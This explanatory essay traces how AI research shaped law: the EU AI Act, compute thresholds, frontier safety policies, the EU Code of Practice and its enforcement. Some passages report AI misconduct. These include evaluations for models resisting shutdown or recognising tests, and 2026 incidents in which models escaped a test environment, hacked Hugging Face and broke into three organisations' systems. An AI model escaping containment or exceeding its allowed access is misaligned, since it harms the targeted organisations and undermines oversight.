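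The wording is good evidence that research influenced the law, because the drafters used a term that researchers had invented. The research probably reached them through the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, which discussed adversarial examples in a technical report on robustness and explainability in 2020, before the proposal. However, nothing in the Act records which papers the drafters read. The ISO overview probably mattered less, since it appeared in the same year as the proposal. In Europe, the law took up the research result before there was a standard that companies could follow to comply. Five years later, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) still describes mature, shared methods for AI as "emerging".

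### Datasheets, model cards and the Act's annexes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, poor records of where data came from made mistakes in AI diagnostic tools harder to find. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, recounts that researchers building tools to detect the disease in adults often used data from children as their examples of healthy patients, so the tools learned to recognise children.

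Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their characteristics and recommended uses, and the researchers wanted datasets to have one too. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, whom it included, how they collected and labelled the data, and what it should not be used for.

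Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a matching document for finished models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), first posted in October 2018. A model card describes a model's intended use and reports its performance separately for different groups. For the hiring tool, a model card would show both error rates, 4% and 9%, instead of a single average of 6.5% that hides the gap.

Annex IV of the Commission's proposal listed the technical documentation that a provider of a high-risk system would have to keep. This included data requirements "in terms of datasheets", covering where the training data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. It also included the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, which is the central idea of a model card, although the annex did not use that name.

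Here too the draft law would make a voluntary practice compulsory. It would also require more information than the researchers had asked for, including details of design choices, computing resources and later changes to the system. But the researchers had designed their documents largely for people outside the company. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that providers would not have to publish the technical documentation and would have to show it only to organisations involved in regulation or conformity assessment. Users and the public would receive much less information.

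The evidence of influence is a little weaker than for adversarial examples. "Datasheet" is an old engineering word, but the annex applied it to training data and required much of the same information that Gebru and colleagues had asked for, so the drafters very likely knew of the idea. It is only plausible that model cards influenced the annex. The final Act does name them, in a recital that encourages open-source developers to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets", but recitals explain a law and create no duties. Developers now often publish model cards voluntarily and decide what to include. The documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems is not yet compulsory, because the dates were postponed.

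### Early criticism of the role of standards bodies

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft Act, even though its text mentioned neither. Providers could choose whether to follow a standard, but following one would be cheaper and safer, especially given the draft's fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. They therefore thought "the real rule-making" would probably happen in standardisation. Most providers of high-risk systems would also assess their own compliance, so often no independent body would check how they had applied the standard before a product went on sale.

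Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the committees were fit to make value judgments that affect people's rights, as the Ada Lovelace Institute did two years later. Consumer groups had little money to take part, most of the affected communities had no experience of standardisation, and the European Parliament had no binding veto over the resulting standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warned that courts might find that the Commission had unlawfully handed its rule-making power to private bodies.

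In *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (December 2021), McFadden, Jones and colleagues noted that the draft's use of standards had so far provoked little academic debate. They accepted the basic model but wanted ways for human rights groups to participate meaningfully, training for newcomers and a faster procedure. They also thought the standards bodies had far too few resources for what they hoped to do. Giving the job to the Commission would not necessarily have been better. Its common specifications for medical devices had mixed results, and some in the industry complained that they demanded more than the law itself and showed a poor grasp of current practice.

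As Goodman explains, defenders of the model reply that legislators are too slow and know too little about the technology to write this kind of detail into a statute. The history of ISO/IEC 24029 supports this defence. Specialists needed more than two years to produce just an overview of how to assess robustness, and if a parliament had written a test into law in 2021, it would probably have chosen a bad one. But the argument justifies leaving the test method to experts, not the decision about how many people a system may wrongly reject. The two are hard to separate, because an engineer who chooses ε for a robustness test also decides which attacks a product may fail to withstand.

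Goodman expected a different failure from the one the critics of 2021 feared. He thought standards bodies would probably avoid the "hard normative questions", such as how representative a dataset must be, leaving companies without clear answers. He wanted regulators and companies to develop shared conventions in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision. The kind of standard determines which failure occurs. A committee that sets a numerical limit makes the value judgment itself, while one that prescribes only procedures, as JTC 21 did in EN 18286, leaves most of it to the company.

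## Training compute as a legal threshold, 2020 to 2026

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Between 2023 and 2025 the US federal government, the EU, California and New York adopted rules that depend on it. The idea came from research on how language models improve with scale, and lawmakers took it up before any standards committee had settled how to count the operations.

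### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Loss fell smoothly as training compute C grew, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one, so a developer could estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it.

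In March 2022, after training more than 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%.

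Parameter count would have been a poor legal measure, since Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size. But the result also exposed a weakness in using compute, because the two models differed in ability despite similar training compute. The scaling laws measured only how more compute lowers loss, while a compute threshold also depends on lower loss bringing more capability and more capability bringing more risk.

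### The estimate C ≈ 6ND

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

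6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

These are the approximate sizes of two models that Meta released in 2024. Only the larger one exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Neither reaches the American threshold of 10^26, which would have required training the larger model on about 41 trillion tokens.

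### How the AI Act came to cover models

The Commission's 2021 proposal set duties according to a system's intended purpose. A hiring tool was high-risk because employers would use it to choose between applicants. But a large language model can sort job applications, write code or answer medical questions, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for.

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out how to adapt the requirements. The Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on "foundation models", with no compute threshold. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for young European AI companies.

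In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. There was no accepted test for dangerous capabilities, so the negotiators used training compute to identify the second group. The Commission explained at the time that a threshold of 10^25 operations would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the figure was based on the leading models of 2023 and not on a measured level of danger. An American executive order had used the same kind of measure five weeks earlier and may have been the source of the idea, although the European threshold was ten times lower.

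### The thresholds and their legal effects

| Instrument | Training operations | Effect of crossing the line | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports its training, security and safety tests to the federal government | Ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order |
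| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | Indication that the model is general-purpose | In use, but not binding |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Model counts as a "frontier model"; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
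| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Applies from January 2027 |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the 70-billion-parameter model is general-purpose because its training compute is 63 times the indicative figure. Of the two models, the Act presumes that only the larger one poses systemic risk. That model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

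The presumption works against the company here, unlike the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The American laws do not provide for such classification. Their figure comes from the revoked order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that this order inspired the thresholds in later US bills.

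### Why compute may predict risk poorly

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of these thresholds in July 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

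Better algorithms are one reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. At the fastest, it would take less than 10^20, which a single good graphics card could perform in a few weeks. The fastest rate seems unlikely to have held for three years across all capabilities, but even the slowest would bring the compute needed from the threshold to far below it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model performed comparably to leading closed models, and the 6ND formula puts V3's main training run at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

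A developer can also build on compute that someone else has used. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed part of this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

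The thresholds don't count the compute used to run a trained model, known as inference compute. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of ten. If a user lets it try 20 times and can reliably recognise a correct answer, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, with no change in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found none that attached an obligation to inference.

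*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, and acknowledges that this measure is imperfect. It would also be awkward to put into law, because someone would have to choose the weights and a developer can't know before release how much compute customers will use on a problem.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defended it as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, with safeguards then decided through evaluations and risk assessments. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and an outsider can check the figure against the hardware. Capability evaluations measure something closer to what lawmakers care about, but they need a model to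 test, cost much more, and give results that depend on the test setup. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise calls the measure pragmatic but indirect and values it because it allows early intervention.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute more than the critics suggest. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some of these involve training large models. Limiting compute could therefore slow the progress that erodes a threshold. That would help governments that want to restrict compute, but the laws in the table only use it as a threshold.

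The filter argument is convincing for models that a threshold catches unnecessarily, because their developers face only some extra testing and paperwork, and in the EU they can contest the classification. The argument is weaker for dangerous models that the threshold misses, because those models never get the closer look. The European Commission can still bring such a model under the rules by designating it, if it learns of the danger. The California and New York laws have no similar provision, so more depends on whether the threshold is set at the right level.

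### Who can change the number

*Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this by delegated act, a faster procedure in which the Parliament and the Council can object but do not renegotiate the law. In August 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had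 urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the figure in force.

The two main arguments for updating the threshold point in opposite directions, which helps explain the delay. The threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but it has to rise as developers spend more if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Act supports both readings, because it mentions algorithmic improvements but defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Measuring compute more carefully would not settle which purpose the threshold should serve.

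California considered letting officials update its legal thresholds but did not adopt the idea. SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, set figures that would have applied until the Government Operations Agency adopted its own, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" so that the law could keep up with the technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis records that legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

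Under SB 53 as enacted, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend new definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York also put its threshold in a statute. Congress had made a similar choice when it tied duties in the Clean Air Act to a fixed ozone limit. The federal order let the Commerce Department revise its threshold, but the order lapsed before the department did so. None of the thresholds had changed by the autumn of 2026.

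### Counting without a standard

No European standard for counting compute is on the way either. European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission's own guidelines fill some of the gap by accepting either the 6ND formula or a calculation from hardware. The hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

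The two methods can give different results. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time for its 405-billion-parameter model. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, training took 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% more than the formula gives. Both figures are well above the 10^25 threshold, but the guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could actually be above the threshold.

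Larger disagreements come from what people include. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Someone who puts the larger number into the formula gets 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.3 × 10^24 and wrongly places the model above the European threshold. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training text. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 in all. The AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation towards the total, which brings the smaller model to 1.03 × 10^25 and into the systemic-risk tier. SB 53's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data.

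Even the unit is used inconsistently. FLOP usually means a number of floating-point operations and FLOPS a rate per second, yet CSIS explains the thresholds as operations "per second". Blind and Gauch wanted standards bodies to supply this kind of shared vocabulary at the start of a new field.

### The dispute in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the American threshold. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure includes training after the initial stage. A commenter there noted that the company's largest models could still have used more. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under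 SB 53, but many of its releases would not need the safety information that the law requires with each new frontier model.

A lower threshold would cover those models, but also more companies. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, arguing that smaller developers would bear costs that large laboratories can absorb more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's figures suggest that only some leading models reach that level. A revenue test like California's would address much of Sacks's objection, though it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, still treats which companies such laws should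 cover as an open design choice.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but it covers only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text in the same way, so a legal limit on loss would need an agreed test method even more than a limit on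 compute does.

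## Company safety policies become commitments and an EU code, 2023 to 2026

Compute thresholds identify models that deserve a closer look, but they don't specify what developers should look for or what they should do if they find it. In Europe, much of the answer came from a research proposal that AI companies turned into their own policies. The companies then promised governments that they would keep such policies, and the EU based part of a code of practice on them.

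### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that rules based on intended use, like those in the draft AI Act, could miss models with abilities dangerous enough to do harm even in a use that looked safe. They wanted developers to test the model itself. One kind of evaluation would measure whether it could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other would measure whether it tended to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

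The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including exploiting security flaws, helping to build weapons, deceiving people and recognising when a test is under way. Its rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its training had gone wrong.

Developers were supposed to use the results to make decisions. A developer could delay a large training run if smaller models gave worrying results, or pause a run if worrying results appeared during training. It could then look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, it could add safeguards or decide to withhold the model. Shevlane and colleagues thought that risky training runs might one day need approval from an outside auditor or regulator, but in 2023 few auditors could have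 assessed them.

Thirteen of the 21 researchers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so these companies contributed to the idea before it became policy or law.

### How a frontier safety policy works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with help from ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluation team that later became METR. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each policy links capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions.

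Anthropic went through these steps before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make biological or similar weapons. In one test, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though the test did not prove that it had. Its policy then called for filters to block answers about such weapons and for tighter security against theft of the model. The company put these safeguards in place and released the model, which the policy would otherwise have required it to hold back.

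The company itself chooses the threshold, designs the test, judges the safeguards and makes the decision. It can also amend the policy, at the risk of public criticism.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

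The commitments helped spread safety policies beyond the three companies that first adopted them. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered the policies of twelve companies. But the commitments had no legal force, and governments neither set the thresholds nor penalised companies that missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates its Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, six months later.

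### Drafting and signing the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not specify how providers of models with systemic risk should carry out their duties, so a code of practice was to explain this, at least until there were standards. In 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part. The chairs collected comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for providers, according to the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

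The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties it covers began. Drafting took nine months, compared with 41 months from request to citation for the quality management standard EN 18286. The chairs had to consider objections, but they did not need the near-unanimous agreement that a standards committee seeks.

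The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its duties. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

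A company that signs this chapter must write a safety and security framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of capability and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. When it releases a model, it also gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for releasing it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the frameworks as the companies' safety policies under another name. It calls the reports "basically system cards", the documents that developers already publish with new models.

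Other parts of the Code closely resemble published research. Of the nine dangerous capabilities in the 2023 paper, all but political strategy have close counterparts in the Code's list of 14. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the drafting of the Code. The Code also defines the outside attackers that companies should expect as about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This matches a definition the research organisation RAND published in 2024, except that RAND gave the budget in dollars.

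About two dozen companies signed the Code within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to prove that they do.

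### When a developer must hold back

The rule on when to stop appears at every stage from the research paper to the Code.

| Document | When the developer should hold back | Who sets the limit | What follows if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Test results are worrying enough | The developer, perhaps later with an auditor or regulator | Nothing, since this was a research proposal |
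| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | A model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready | The company | The company answers to its board and the public |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | The company, with outside advice | Public criticism |
| Code of Practice, July 2025 | The company has not determined that the risks are acceptable | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office | The Commission can demand changes or impose a fine if the company has also broken the Act |

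The Code is the most demanding of the four. Companies must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for later improvements in the model. They must also explain each decision to proceed with development, internal use or release.

However, none of the documents contains a figure for acceptable risk. A comparable standard for the hiring tool would require the seller to choose and justify a limit on the ratio of error rates, without naming 1.25 or any other number. The chairs thus avoided a value judgement they had little authority to make, but left it to companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

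### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only those standards bring a presumption of conformity. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that follows the Code can offer this as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

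The Code had official backing, but it does not create a presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard does, because it did not go through the national votes and citation in the Official Journal that such a standard needs. If it had created a presumption, a group of appointed experts could have shifted the burden of proof onto the Commission.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that sign the Code still benefit from less paperwork, more legal certainty and greater trust than if they proved compliance another way. The Act treats the Code as an interim solution until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026, so the interim period could last for years.

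### Who inside a company is responsible for risk

Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for risk within the company among four roles. A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. Auditors check whether these arrangements work and report to the board.

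Under the Code, a company organised this way is presumed to have fulfilled that part of the commitment, but the presumption gives it no protection under the Act. Banks have long used a similar division of work, known as the three lines model, and the researcher Jonas Schuett proposed it for AI companies in 2022.

It can be hard to tell which role a job belongs to. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company applied its safety policy. His appointment fits the Code's model if the post counts as responsibility for risks that research creates, but it may not if the post counts as monitoring, because he would also help to direct the research. The Code allows other arrangements, but a company would have to defend them without the presumption.

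The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It interprets the commitment as a court would, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set priorities for companies and provide a detailed checklist for allocating the four roles.

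Here the legal text came first and created the demand for research, whereas researchers discovered adversarial examples before lawmakers wrote them into the Act. The report is not binding, since the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but a company that ignored the checklist might have to explain why. Practice from other industries may also transfer imperfectly, because an AI company has few serious incidents to learn from, while a bank's risk officer can study decades of loan defaults.

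### Whether companies can weaken their own duties

If a law adopts what companies already do, the companies have helped to write their own duties and may be able to weaken them by doing less. The Code's definitions partly support this objection. Many of its measures require whatever is "appropriate", which companies can often satisfy by following best practice. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best at the time. If all of these providers dropped an expensive test, it would no longer count as best practice.

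Some important measures in the Code, including those on model evaluations, require methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, a level beyond best practice. Companies cannot lower that level just by agreeing among themselves, because university researchers and government institutes also help to set it. Even so, the companies employ many of the leading researchers and have the best access to the models.

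CSET replies to the objection that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter requires companies, for example, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to the AI Office within five days, and a death within ten.

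Changes in company policies provide some further evidence that the Code influences companies, as well as the reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main risks that its Preparedness Framework tracked. Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI signed it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy in September, ten weeks after the Code was published. The timing suggests that the Code influenced this change, although the company may have planned it earlier. METR, which had helped with the first company policy, then based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code.

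Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the strongest evidence for the objection. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also said that evaluation methods often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

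These reasons are serious, but they applied at least partly in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because the company would keep it even when doing so became difficult. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the change in November 2026 when it organised a public statement against the company. Critics of voluntary policies had long warned that a company could withdraw its promises under commercial pressure.

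Defenders of the Code can reply that Anthropic's decision changed nothing in the Code or the Act. A signatory may still go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with no exception for what competitors do. If the policy also served as Anthropic's framework under the Code, the company had to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days and explain how and why it had changed. Anthropic could leave the Code, but it would still be subject to the Act.

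The reply holds for the rule itself but not for the level of risk at which it applies. A company still defines its own capability levels and can raise them or accept more risk. The AI Office would then have to notice and object, which takes staff who can check the company's tests. The boiler industry also helped to write the code that American states later made compulsory, but that code required a boiler to withstand a stated pressure, which an inspector could check. Companies are also trying to influence future rules. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the developers that supported industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

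### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, soon after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had informed the Commission before telling the public, according to Euronext.

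By the end of August, the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. More than 30 companies received requests. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), so some recipients had not signed the Code. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not made this threat over specific incidents before.

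OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

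The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Under the Code, a company's report on a model should include information relevant to whether its safeguards still work, such as whether the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The drafters had therefore recognised the problem by July 2025, but the Code does not specify how readable the reasoning must be.

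On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, monitoring and the possibility that AI systems might improve themselves. The panel's 60 independent experts include Bengio, Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, who all helped to lead the drafting of the Code. Bengio and Anderljung had also contributed to the research proposal. Their experience is useful, but the Commission is relying partly on the Code's own drafters for advice on enforcing the rules and on how well they work.

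Some researchers and campaigners doubt that information requests are enough. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other organisations complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and compute and, where necessary, move on to its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

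The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its main legal difficulty is that both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act applies to such research. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

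Companies that sign the Code also agree to manage risk during development, but the Code cannot extend the Act's scope. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to fine either company for what happened in those tests, even though both signed the Code.

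## Voluntary frameworks and state laws in the United States, 2023 to 2026

The United States has no general AI law like the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes guidance on AI risks but cannot enforce it. Several states have passed AI laws, some of which give legal weight to NIST's documents or to standards in general. But no state can tell NIST what to write, whereas the European Commission requests harmonised standards and checks them before they take legal effect.

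### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

In a law that took effect at the start of 2021, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked the public for information that July, held three workshops and published two full drafts, and about 240 organisations commented. It released the framework on 26 January 2023. The work took about 18 months, compared with 41 for the European quality management standard EN 18286. One reason for the difference is that NIST's staff weighed the comments and settled the text themselves, without needing a vote. The framework is therefore official guidance, not a standard that a committee agreed by consensus.

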